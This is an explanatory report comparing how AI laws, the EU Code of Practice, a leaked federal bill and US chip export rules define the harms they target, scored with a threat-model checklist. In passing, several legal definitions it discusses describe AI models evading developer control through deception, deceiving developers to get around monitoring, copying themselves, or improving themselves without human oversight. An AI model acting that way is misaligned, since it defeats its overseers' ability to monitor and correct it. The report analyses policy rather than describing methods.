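# How AI laws, export rules and company safety frameworks state the harm they target

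## What a threat model is and where a rule can state one

A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, by what steps, to whom and how badly. Computer security engineers use threat models to plan their defenses. The idea is now also used in debates about artificial intelligence (AI), where governments and companies are writing rules against harms, some of which have never occurred.

These rules include statutes, such as California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act; export restrictions, such as the 2022 US rule on chips used to train AI models; and safety frameworks, which are AI companies' policies on how they identify and handle severe risks from their own models. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that US state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. The media describe them all as "AI legislation", although they cover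 matters as different as deepfakes, biased decision systems and rogue AI.

Drafters differ widely in how much of a threat model they state. Some give numbers of deaths and amounts of money. Others go straight to what people must do, leaving readers to infer what harm the drafters feared. A vague purpose might weaken compliance, make it hard to tell whether a rule works, or misdirect later revisions, though it might do none of these if everyone knows what they have to do.

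### The idea in computer security

Adam Shostack, who worked on threat modeling at Microsoft, developed four questions between 2006 and 2014. *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) explains why he worded each as he did.

A team begins by asking "What are we working on?" and usually answers with a sketch of the system, or of the part it is about to change. It then asks "What can go wrong?" Shostack keeps the wording loose so that people without security training can answer and the meeting does not turn into an argument about what a threat is. *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling*, from Shostack + Associates, defines a threat in technology as an action that can cause harm, but some security specialists use the word for the attacker. The third question is "What are we going to do about it?" The team may reduce the risk, remove it, accept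 it or pass it to someone else. The last question is "Did we do a good job?", which for Shostack covers both effectiveness and efficiency.

Suppose a team is building a login page. An attacker with a list of stolen passwords could try them one after another, so the team caps login attempts. A few months later, it checks whether break-ins have fallen and how many honest customers the cap has locked out.

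Shostack thinks the questions also work outside technology, such as for crossing a busy street. When we apply them to a law, what "we are working on" is the activity the law covers, such as training large AI models. What can go wrong is the harm, and what we are going to do about it is the duty, meaning whatever the law requires someone to do or not do. Whoever evaluates the law some years later judges whether we did a good job. Every law contains a duty, because it would have no effect without one, but many laws don't clearly state what can go wrong.

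A law is only partly comparable to a software threat model, which a team writes for its own use and can change within a week. Legislators write for people who took no part in the drafting, and they may vote for the same duty while fearing different harms.

*Harm, Safety, Effective AI Risk Management, and Regulation* (2024), a blog post from the American Enterprise Institute, gives a reason to doubt that anyone can write a threat model for today's AI. It says that to manage a harm, a regulator needs a theory of how the harm arises, a way to detect it and an instrument to prevent or soften it. It argues that regulators can't meet the first requirement for large language models, because people put them to countless uses that the developers did not choose, so any list of risks will contain only those that somebody has already met. This is a good argument against demanding a complete list, but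 a much weaker one against asking drafters to write down the harms they already had in mind.

### Where drafters can put the harm

One place a rule can state a threat model is a purpose clause, which declares what the law is for. The US Export Administration Act of 1979, which Congress largely repealed in 2018, had a long one. In the text on govinfo, the US government's publishing site, one item comes close to a threat model. It describes foreign countries restricting access to supplies and thereby causing serious inflation or a serious shortage in the United States.

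Drafters can also explain their reasons before the operative text begins. EU laws open with numbered recitals, and US agencies publish a preamble with each regulation. Neither creates duties by itself, but courts consult both when the operative words are unclear. US statutes often include legislative findings, in which the legislature states what it believes the facts to be, for instance that AI models may soon help people make weapons.

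A definition can have more legal force than a finding. If a statute defines "catastrophic risk" and then requires companies to assess it, they have to apply that definition to comply. The definition may also include a severity threshold, an amount of harm at which the rule applies, such as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

Finally, the harm may appear nowhere in the document. Readers then infer it from speeches, from which agency enforces the rule, or from the list of things the rule covers. Their inference may well be right, but two careful readers can reach different answers. In this report, "stated harm" therefore means only a harm that the document itself gives as its target.

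### Proxies, compute thresholds and frontier models

Many AI rules set a compute threshold, a number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, such as 10<sup>26</sup>. Laws usually use this number to identify frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Drafters use training compute as a measurable proxy for harm, so the number is not a severity threshold, though a reader could easily mistake it for one.

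*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a threshold as a simple decision rule that gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds a fixed value of some quantity. President Biden's executive order on AI used 10<sup>26</sup> training operations and the EU AI Act uses 10<sup>25</sup>, while SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, used a training cost of $100 million. Other fields have long used thresholds. US law limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million and subjects banks with $250 billion or more in assets to closer supervision. The lead limit applies to the substance that poisons the child, whereas training compute is only distantly related to any injury. According to the California report, policymakers have used compute as a proxy for greater capabilities, greater misuse risks, greater downstream harm, or some mixture of these.

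A developer can estimate compute before training starts, whereas test results require a model to test, and effects on the public appear only after release. A duty that depends on compute can therefore apply early, though outsiders may find the figure hard to check without a way to monitor the developer's computers. The report's default advice is to match the threshold to the regulation's purpose, using test results for dangerous skills if the worry is misuse, or a measure of impact, such as the number of users, if the worry is large-scale disruption. To follow this advice, a regulator must first decide which harm it wants to prevent.

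Compute can be a poor proxy for capability because developers keep finding other ways to make models more capable. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives the example of pre-training compute, the computing power used in the first and broadest stage of training. Reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model learns from rewards, has grown in importance, and so has the computing power a model uses while it runs. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that existing thresholds attach no duty to the computing power used while a model runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and fine-tuning, a further round of training that typically takes less than 1% of the original compute.

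Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure, reports that Anthropic called 10<sup>26</sup> a starting point when it supported SB 53, and that it has recommended 10<sup>25</sup> since June.

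Researchers disagree about how to respond to this. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) reports that some favor compute thresholds if governments execute them well, some would avoid them as poor proxies, and others would use them only alongside measures closer to the risk. The answer depends partly on the threshold's purpose, which can't be determined from the number alone. McCandlish's disclosure is a strong reason to lower the threshold if 10<sup>26</sup> stands for dangerous ability, but a much weaker one if it stands for the size of the developer's budget and is meant to spare small firms the paperwork.

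A recent discussion of a different proxy, pretraining loss, shows how drafters could do better. Pretraining loss measures how well a model can compress text before any reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that AI companies agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Replying for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) first names the harm he wants to avoid, AI systems improving themselves without human oversight. He then considers how well limits on loss would help avoid it, and finds both advantages and drawbacks. Because he states the harm alongside the proposed measure, readers who disagree with him about loss can see what the disagreement is about.

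### A checklist for reading the documents

To compare documents as different as a statute and a company policy, it helps to put the same points to each. The checklist below is this reference's own and does not come from any law or standard. It has six parts. Here it is at work on an invented rule:

*A developer shall file a safety plan with the Department before releasing any model whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The purpose of this section is to prevent mass casualties from biological weapons that people build with the help of AI.*

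| Part | What the text would need to contain | The invented rule |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the harm | The person, group, state or AI system that would cause it | Partly. It is "people", who could be terrorists, a government or a careless laboratory |
| Capability | What the model can do that makes the harm possible | Partly. The model gives "help", of no particular kind |
| Pathway | The steps from the capability to the harm | Partly. There is help, then a weapon, then casualties, with the steps between left out |
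| Outcome | What happens, and to whom | Yes. People are killed or injured |
| Severity | How much harm counts | Partly. "Mass" has no number |
| Link from proxy to harm | A reason why the measured quantity tracks the harm | No. Nothing connects 10<sup>26</sup> operations with biological weapons |

The rule would require the same thing of the same developers if its purpose sentence were removed, but every row of the table would then read "no".

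The Department could fill the last row with one more sentence, saying that in its tests no model below 10<sup>26</sup> operations could guide a beginner through the difficult steps of making a pathogen. That claim might be false, but other people could check it. If a smaller model later managed the task, the Department would know that its figure was out of date.

Only the document's own text counts toward the checklist, not press releases or speeches. A "partly" is a judgment call, and readers will sometimes disagree with it. The score does not measure how good a rule is, because drafters could fill all six rows with a far-fetched scenario, and a rule that fills none could still prevent a great deal of harm.

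### Vague harms and vague duties

A complaint that an AI law is "vague" can mean that the law is unclear about the harm it targets or about what it requires people to do.

Legal theory has a well-known pair of terms for the duty. A rule, in the narrow sense, fixes in advance exactly what people must do, as a speed limit does. A standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, leaves a court or an official to decide afterwards what the situation required. Neither term has anything to do with how clearly the drafters described the harm, so all four combinations are possible:

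| | Precise duty | Vague duty |
|---|---|---|
| **Precise harm** | File a plan for any model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, to keep beginners from building a biological weapon that could kill 50 people | Take reasonable care to keep beginners from building a biological weapon that could kill 50 people |
| **Vague harm** | File a plan for any model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, in the interest of safety | Take reasonable care that AI is safe |

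Suppose a rule requires developers to file a plan "in the interest of safety" when training passes a compute threshold. A developer that stops below the threshold, at 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, can file nothing and still comply fully. Because the rule gives no purpose more specific than "safety", a reader can't tell from the text whether stopping there defeats that purpose.

Colorado's AI Act, as enacted in May 2024, named the harm it targeted but left the duty to prevent it vague. Developers of high-risk systems had to use "reasonable care" to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination, partly through risk management programs and impact assessments, but they had to guess how much care would satisfy a court. Even a named harm can be less precise than it looks. Curl and Rozenshtein note that researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of which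 are incompatible with one another, so a system that is fair by one definition may discriminate by another.

Curl and Rozenshtein hold that policymakers' interventions are likely to be more effective the more precisely they identify the harm and the actor best placed to prevent it. An experiment in which people exploit a loosely worded duty cannot fully test this principle, because it does not show how people behave when the duty is exact and only its purpose is unclear. A compute threshold is such a duty when the rule doesn't state the harm it is meant to prevent.

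### What the law obliges rule-makers to say

Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires legal acts to "state the reasons on which they are based". *EU Administrative Law. The Acquis* (Craig, 2010) emphasizes that this duty covers legislation, such as regulations and directives, as well as administrative decisions. The AI Act therefore had to state reasons, but Article 296 does not specify how detailed they must be and does not mention pathways or severity.

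Similarly, the US *Administrative Procedure Act* requires a federal agency that has taken public comments on a proposed regulation to include in the final version "a concise general statement" of its basis and purpose. The Act does not extend this duty to Congress or state legislatures, so legislators include findings and purpose clauses in their statutes by choice.

Most export rules are not subject to this requirement. A section of the 2018 export control statute, also on govinfo, exempts the government's work under that statute, with two exceptions, from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on rulemaking and judicial review. The Act therefore does not require the agency that restricts chip exports to publish a statement of basis and purpose, and an exporter who thinks the agency's reasoning is weak cannot sue under the Act to challenge it. The President must still give one Senate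 committee and one House committee advance notice of changes to the export regulations, with an explanation of their "intent and rationale", but the section does not require anyone to publish that explanation.

An agency can still explain a rule that is exempt. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) advises federal agencies on procedure. Its sourcebook chapter *Administrative Procedure Act* reports that many agencies routinely invite public comment on certain kinds of rules that the Act exempts.

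Companies have no general duty to give reasons for their policies. *The Duty to Give Reasons in the European Legal Area* (2016) describes reason-giving as a fundamental guarantee for citizens who face coercive power, which a company does not exercise when it writes a policy for its own models. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. Elsewhere, a company that explains which harms its framework targets, and why it drew the lines where it did, usually does so by choice.

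## What AI statutes say about the harm they target

California, New York and Illinois each define the harm their AI statutes target, giving a number of casualties and an amount of money. The European Union, Colorado and China target broader or quite different harms, mostly without numbers. A stated harm has legal effect only if deleting it, or changing its figures, would change what somebody has to do, which is not true of the purpose sentence in the invented rule above.

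### California's catastrophic risk

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. Most of its duties depend on the term "catastrophic risk". The statute's definition, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets a severity threshold and requires the harm to come about in one of several listed ways.

To reach the threshold, an incident has to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. All the harm has to come from a single incident, and the developer's work on the model, or its use or release of it, has to contribute materially. In that incident the model must do at least one of these things:

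- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The risk must also be "foreseeable and material", but the statute attaches no probability to those words.

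Under California's SB 53, a model poses a catastrophic risk only if the harm it could cause reaches the statute's threshold and also arises by one of three routes. *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, misreads this definition by listing the casualty figure and the three routes as four alternatives. If they were alternatives, a model that gave expert help with a chemical weapon would pose a catastrophic risk even if the weapon could hurt only one person.

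The definition covers only harm from a "single incident", which excludes harm that builds up slowly, such as damage to many users' mental health. It may also exclude thousands of small scams run by an unsupervised model, even if they bring in more than $1 billion in total. Theft by false pretenses is on the list, but a court would have to decide whether the scams count as one incident.

The words "no meaningful human oversight" in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk probably exclude an attack in which a criminal uses a model to shut down a power grid and directs it at each step. Yet the legislature's findings give "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" as an example of the catastrophic risks that concern it, without limiting it to unsupervised models. Companies have to follow the definition, which is narrower than the findings.

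The statute also has exceptions that let developers disregard the lawful activity of the federal government, harm done together with other software if the model made no material contribution, and information that the public could find in much the same form from another source. The last exception tests for marginal risk, the risk that a model adds beyond what other tools already make possible. The other source can't be a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data), so a developer can't excuse its own model by pointing out that a competitor's gives the same answers.

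The definition of catastrophic risk sets the scope of several legal duties, so a threshold of 5,000 casualties instead of 50 would narrow each of them. A large frontier developer, meaning one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company sets the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose such a risk. The company must also publish summaries of its risk assessments before or at release, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. Frontier developers of any size are barred from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

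Under California's AI safety law, a court could decide whether a developer lied about a catastrophic risk or ignored its own framework. But the law's publication and reporting duties give the court no standard for deciding that the risk was too high, and they don't forbid releasing a dangerous model. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* therefore goes too far when it says the catastrophic risk standard creates "a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate". "Due care" appears only in a finding about the legislature's intent. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the law's approach, arguing that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can track.

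Incident reporting doesn't always require 50 casualties. A developer must report a loss of control that causes one death or injury, and the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) if someone is hurt as a result. Even if nobody is hurt, it must report an incident in which a model deceives the developer to get around monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

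One provision gives a rule's purpose legal consequences of its own. California may let developers report incidents under a federal rule instead of the state's if the federal rule is at least as strict and is "intended to assess, detect, or mitigate the catastrophic risk". A federal reporting rule with no clear purpose might not qualify, even if it were strict enough.

SB 53 only partly meets the last item of the checklist, which is to link the proxy to the harm. Its findings connect "advanced" systems with catastrophic risk, but nothing explains why the threshold is 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The legislature said that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies, and conceded that their models might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. The threshold therefore seems to be a proxy partly for danger and partly for company size. From 2027, a state department must advise every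 year on whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers, but its instructions do not mention the 50 casualties or the list of routes.

Stating the harm also let opponents dispute it. A leaked draft of a federal order, quoted in *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*, describes SB 53 as resting on a "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose catastrophic risk. Fair or not, this is an objection to the law's threat model, so supporters can answer it with evidence about weapons, hacking and loss of control.

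### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now has the same definition as California's law. The amended text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same casualty figure, amount of damage, three routes and exceptions. The governor signed it on March 27, 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026).

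New York's law differs from California's in the provisions surrounding the definition of the harm. Its findings mention "catastrophic risks" but omit California's examples of hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and its caveat about smaller companies. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. New York's new AI office must publish an annual report that may recommend updates to any part of the law, including the definition of the harm.

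New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version of the RAISE Act that legislators first passed, defined "critical harm" as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to result from either chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or a model committing a serious crime without meaningful human intervention. The act did not list a model evading control as a separate cause. If a person used the model to do harm, the harm counted against the developer only when the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the misuse was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and reasonable precautions could have prevented or reduced the harm.

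The 2025 text set a higher casualty threshold, but it was stricter in another way, because it banned large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended transparency duties contain no such ban. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed replacing the bill with California's wording almost verbatim, and that legislators negotiated some stronger measures back in. Large developers must now assess and disclose a risk of 60 deaths, which the first version would not have covered. However, the first version would have barred a company from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of 100 deaths.

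Another bill in the New York State Senate would have the AI office set minimum standards for companies' frameworks by July 2028, to "prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The targeted harm would then help determine what a framework must achieve, as well as what it must discuss.

Illinois became the third state to adopt such a law when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in its alert *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), calls the act's definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to those in the other two states' laws. The engrossed bill, an earlier version of the text on the legislature's website (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*), opens with definitions and has no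 findings. It shows which harm the law targets, but not why the legislature thought that harm likely or how it relates to 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

Illinois adds a yearly independent audit. Under the engrossed text, the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and describes any material deviations. This should make it harder to publish a framework and then ignore it. But an auditor could find substantial compliance even if the developer's framework allows a large risk, because the developer chooses its own thresholds.

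A company operating in all three states can therefore use one assessment of catastrophic risk for all of them. Any gap in California's definition, such as the one for human-directed attacks, now exists in all three states.

### Where the three routes came from

President Biden's executive order on AI lists the same three dangers in the same order. Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, broadly trained model that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. Such a model might, for example, make it substantially easier for non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire or use CBRN weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, or evade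 human control through deception or obfuscation.

The order is more specific than SB 53 about who would do the harm and how. It refers to "non-experts", and its four verbs, from "design" to "use", begin to describe a pathway. But its only severity threshold is the word "serious", and the words "such as" leave its list open. California's SB 53 has a closed list and numerical thresholds.

California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, defined "critical harm" partly as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and it covered a model that gave precise instructions for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The 2023 order and SB 1047 thus both covered a human hacker using an AI assistant, but the later SB 53 largely left this case out of its definition.

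In practice, the order's description of harm did little to determine which models had to be reported. Developers of dual-use foundation models had to report their training plans and safety tests to the government, but the order used compute thresholds to identify those models until the Commerce Department set technical criteria. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*).

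### A casualty figure as a condition for blocking a model

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft's definition of catastrophic risk closely follows California's, but the draft uses the figures in that definition to limit when the government may stop a model. Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026) includes part of the definition.

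*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The risk would have to be of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, caused by a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal court. According to Novara Media, officials would also have to show that nothing else could prevent the catastrophe.

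The casualty figure drew immediate criticism. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that critics accused Anthropic of letting tech firms "dictate acceptable body counts". TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) criticized the proposal for seeming to treat 49 deaths and $999 million in damage as acceptable.

One reply is that any trigger needs a number, and some harm will fall just below whatever number drafters choose. *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (Neely, 2026) makes the related point that a threshold for using one particular power does not declare smaller harms acceptable. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that the language came from California law, and that the bill would leave companies liable and the government free to use its other tools. He also acknowledged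 that it might be time to re-evaluate the thresholds.

Neely's point answers the criticism about body counts fairly well, since a law with stricter penalties for stealing more than $1,000 doesn't approve of stealing $900. But it doesn't show that the California figures suit their new use in Anthropic's draft. Under SB 53, some assessment and disclosure requirements don't apply to a risk below the threshold. Under Anthropic's draft, the blocking order wouldn't apply to such a risk, and the draft would also override some state AI laws and bar other agencies from suspending the model.

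The word "imminent" may matter more than the casualty figure. An engineered pandemic would kill far more than 50 people, so the government could easily meet that threshold. It would have much more trouble showing that the harm was imminent if a model could help build a pathogen but no one was known to be trying to build one. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI whom Novara Media quotes, called the test an "absurdly high bar". Neely also expects the meaning of "imminent" and the burden of proof to matter more than the headline figures.

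Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, writes that a further obstacle is the court's duty to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, points out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The stated harm is therefore a condition for an order, but the draft does not tell the court to weigh it against the harm the order would do.

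In June, Anthropic asked Congress to address four categories of catastrophic risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and the use of AI to speed up AI development (Quartz, 2026). The draft's reported grounds for a blocking order leave out the last of these, although Hashim says the draft has other provisions on automated AI research.

A trigger doesn't have to include a number. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and no casualty figure limits that power. Without a figure, though, companies and courts have less to go on when they argue about whether the Commission has used the power properly.

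### Systemic risk in the EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" for large-scale dangers from the most capable general-purpose models. Under Article 3(65), the risk must be specific to those models' "high-impact capabilities" and have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The effects must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, for instance from a model to the many products other companies build on it.

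The EU definition of systemic risk covers far more than the American definition. A model could pose a systemic risk without injuring anyone, for example by discriminating against job applicants across Europe or spreading false stories on a large scale during an election. But the definition gives no figures, which leaves "significant" open to wide interpretation.

The harm also has little effect on which models the rules cover. The Act classifies a model as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It presumes that a model has them if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A model therefore qualifies by being close to the frontier, and the most advanced models would qualify even if all AI models were harmless. The company can then argue that its model is an exception and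 poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold.

The stated harm matters much more once a model is in the category, because Article 55 then requires the provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The provider needs a definition of systemic risk to know what to assess.

Recital 110 gives examples, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. It also lists concerns from international discussions, including CBRN weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control, models that copy themselves, bias and threats to privacy. Its last example is an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting up to an entire city or community, which is the closest the Act comes to a severity threshold for these models. Recital 111 gives a reason for using compute,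 which none of the three American states does. It describes training compute as one of the relevant approximations of a model's capabilities, given the state of the art when the Act took effect, but doesn't link those capabilities to any particular harm.

A company that tried to work through all of recital 110 would hardly know where to start. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, narrows the task. Companies choose whether to sign it, and those that do can use it to show that they comply with the Act. For every model in the category, signatories must address four named risks:

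- CBRN attacks and accidents, especially where a model makes them easier or more damaging
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- cyber offence, including attacks on critical infrastructure
- harmful manipulation, which means strategically distorting the beliefs or behavior of large populations or important decision-makers

The first three risks closely resemble the American routes, but the cyber risk covers models that enable attacks, so it includes a human hacker using an AI assistant. Manipulation, the fourth, has no counterpart in SB 53. Recital 110 also mentions discrimination, which is not one of the four, but signatories must look for other systemic risks and may identify discrimination as one.

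Under the Code, signatories also write scenarios showing how each risk could come about and set their own criteria for how much risk they will accept. Two signatories could therefore face the same named risk and accept very different levels of it. Leaving these decisions to companies may still be sensible, since they know their models better than the Commission does.

### The EU's list of high-risk uses

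For most other AI systems, the Act names uses instead. Annex III lists eight areas in which AI systems can count as high-risk, including employment, education, credit, policing and border control. A company selling software that ranks job applicants can usually tell that its product is on the list without estimating how many people it might hurt.

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't explain what might go wrong, and the Act describes those harms mostly in its recitals. Recital 57, for example, says that hiring systems can affect people's careers and livelihoods and may perpetuate historical discrimination against women, some age groups, people with disabilities and others. A recruiter would have to follow the rules on high-risk systems even if the Act didn't include that recital.

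However, the law still refers to harm when it sets exceptions to the list, additions to it and providers' duties. A provider can avoid most of the high-risk duties if its system poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. Systems that profile people never qualify for this exception. The Commission can add a use to the list only if its risk is at least as great as that of the uses already there. Providers of covered systems must also identify and manage foreseeable risks to the same three interests. The drafters named activities to make coverage predictable, and referred to harm where they expected the list to cover too much or too little.

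### Discrimination in Colorado and forbidden content in China

Colorado's AI Act, as enacted in 2024, targeted "algorithmic discrimination", a harm that can affect a single person. It defined the term as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors people because of characteristics such as race, age, disability, religion or limited English proficiency. The act covered systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about matters such as jobs, housing, loans, insurance or health care.

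The definition included no casualty figure or compute threshold. Any unlawful discrimination counted, so in that sense the severity was clear. A landlord's small model that unlawfully turned away one tenant could be enough. Drafters could keep the definition short because they relied on the word "unlawful", whose meaning decades of civil rights law had already addressed. No comparable body of law exists for a model evading its developer's control.

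More legal duties depended on the definition of the harm here than in any of the frontier laws. Only the definition established what the duty of reasonable care was meant to prevent. A company that discovered that a high-risk system it used had discriminated also had to notify the attorney general within 90 days. The definition excluded the use of a system solely to test for discrimination, so a company could run such a test without the test itself counting as discrimination.

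China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, are mainly about content. Article 1 lists broad purposes that could apply to almost any law, such as protecting national security and the public interest. Article 4 is more specific and forbids content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, undermines national unity, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or is violent, obscene, or both false and harmful. It also requires providers to prevent discrimination and respect privacy and intellectual property.

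Under Article 4 of China's generative AI measures, the forbidden text or image is itself the violation, whether or not anyone acts on it. This makes the rule easy to enforce, whereas a Californian regulator concerned with catastrophic risk has to imagine a chain of events that ends in mass casualties. Under Article 14, a provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, take corrective steps such as retraining the model, and report it to the authorities. The measures don't explain how a chatbot's answer would endanger national unity, or how many people would have to read it.

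Chinese officials later made the list more concrete. A technical standard from February 2024 sets out 31 security risks and has providers test their models with a bank of at least 2,000 questions. At least 90% of a sample of answers must be acceptable. The standard limits bad output quite precisely, but it doesn't measure any injury that results.

### The texts compared

The table applies the checklist to the rules and guidance governments have adopted or endorsed, including those since amended or repealed. Findings and recitals count as part of the text. For the EU's high-risk list and Colorado's law, the proxy is the kind of use or decision that brings a system under the rules.

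| Text | Source | Capability | Pathway | Outcome | Severity | Link from proxy to harm | Legal work done by the stated harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Sets what developers must assess, disclose and report |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | The same |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | The same, with a yearly audit of compliance |
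| US executive order, 2023 | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | Little, because compute thresholds stood in for it |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Sets what providers must assess and mitigate, but barely affects which models are covered |
| EU Code of Practice | Partly | Yes | Left to companies | Yes | Left to companies | Relies on the Act | Sets the four risks that signatories must always address |
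| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Governs exceptions, additions to the list and risk management |
| Colorado, 2024 law | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes, any unlawful case | No | Defines what the duty of reasonable care is meant to prevent |
| China, Interim Measures, 2023 | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | No | The content bans bind directly, while the general purposes mostly decorate |

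## What export rules on chips and models say about their purpose

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricts US exports of advanced AI chips. A company needs a license to ship a restricted chip to China, and BIS announces in advance how it will treat applications. BIS refuses nearly all applications under a "presumption of denial", while applicants have a realistic chance of approval under "case-by-case review".

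The law exempts most export rules from the usual duty to give reasons, but BIS still opens its rules with a background section. In the sections published between October 2022 and November 2026, it named harms as different as nuclear weapons design, disinformation and the loss of American technological superiority. BIS never set a severity threshold like California's 50 casualties.

### The 2022 chip rule and its 2023 revisions

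On October 7, 2022, BIS announced restrictions on selling China the most powerful chips and the machines that make them. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) states the aim as limiting China's access to advanced computing for military modernization, including nuclear weapons development, and for intelligence gathering and surveillance.

BIS wrote that the Chinese military was already using advanced computing to make faster and more accurate decisions and to improve autonomous systems for radar, jamming and electronic warfare. It said that weapons designers were using it for calculations on nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and that the government was using AI tools to track its citizens. BIS also tightened restrictions on 28 Chinese organizations, including several supercomputing centers and the camera maker Dahua.

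BIS explained how chips help develop weapons most fully for nuclear arms. Modeling a nuclear explosion takes an enormous number of calculations, which faster chips can finish sooner. The agency gave the example of TianHe-1A and TianHe-2, two Chinese supercomputers that a military university had built with American processors. US officials believed China was using them for nuclear weapons work. BIS also cited an intelligence forecast that China would at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade.

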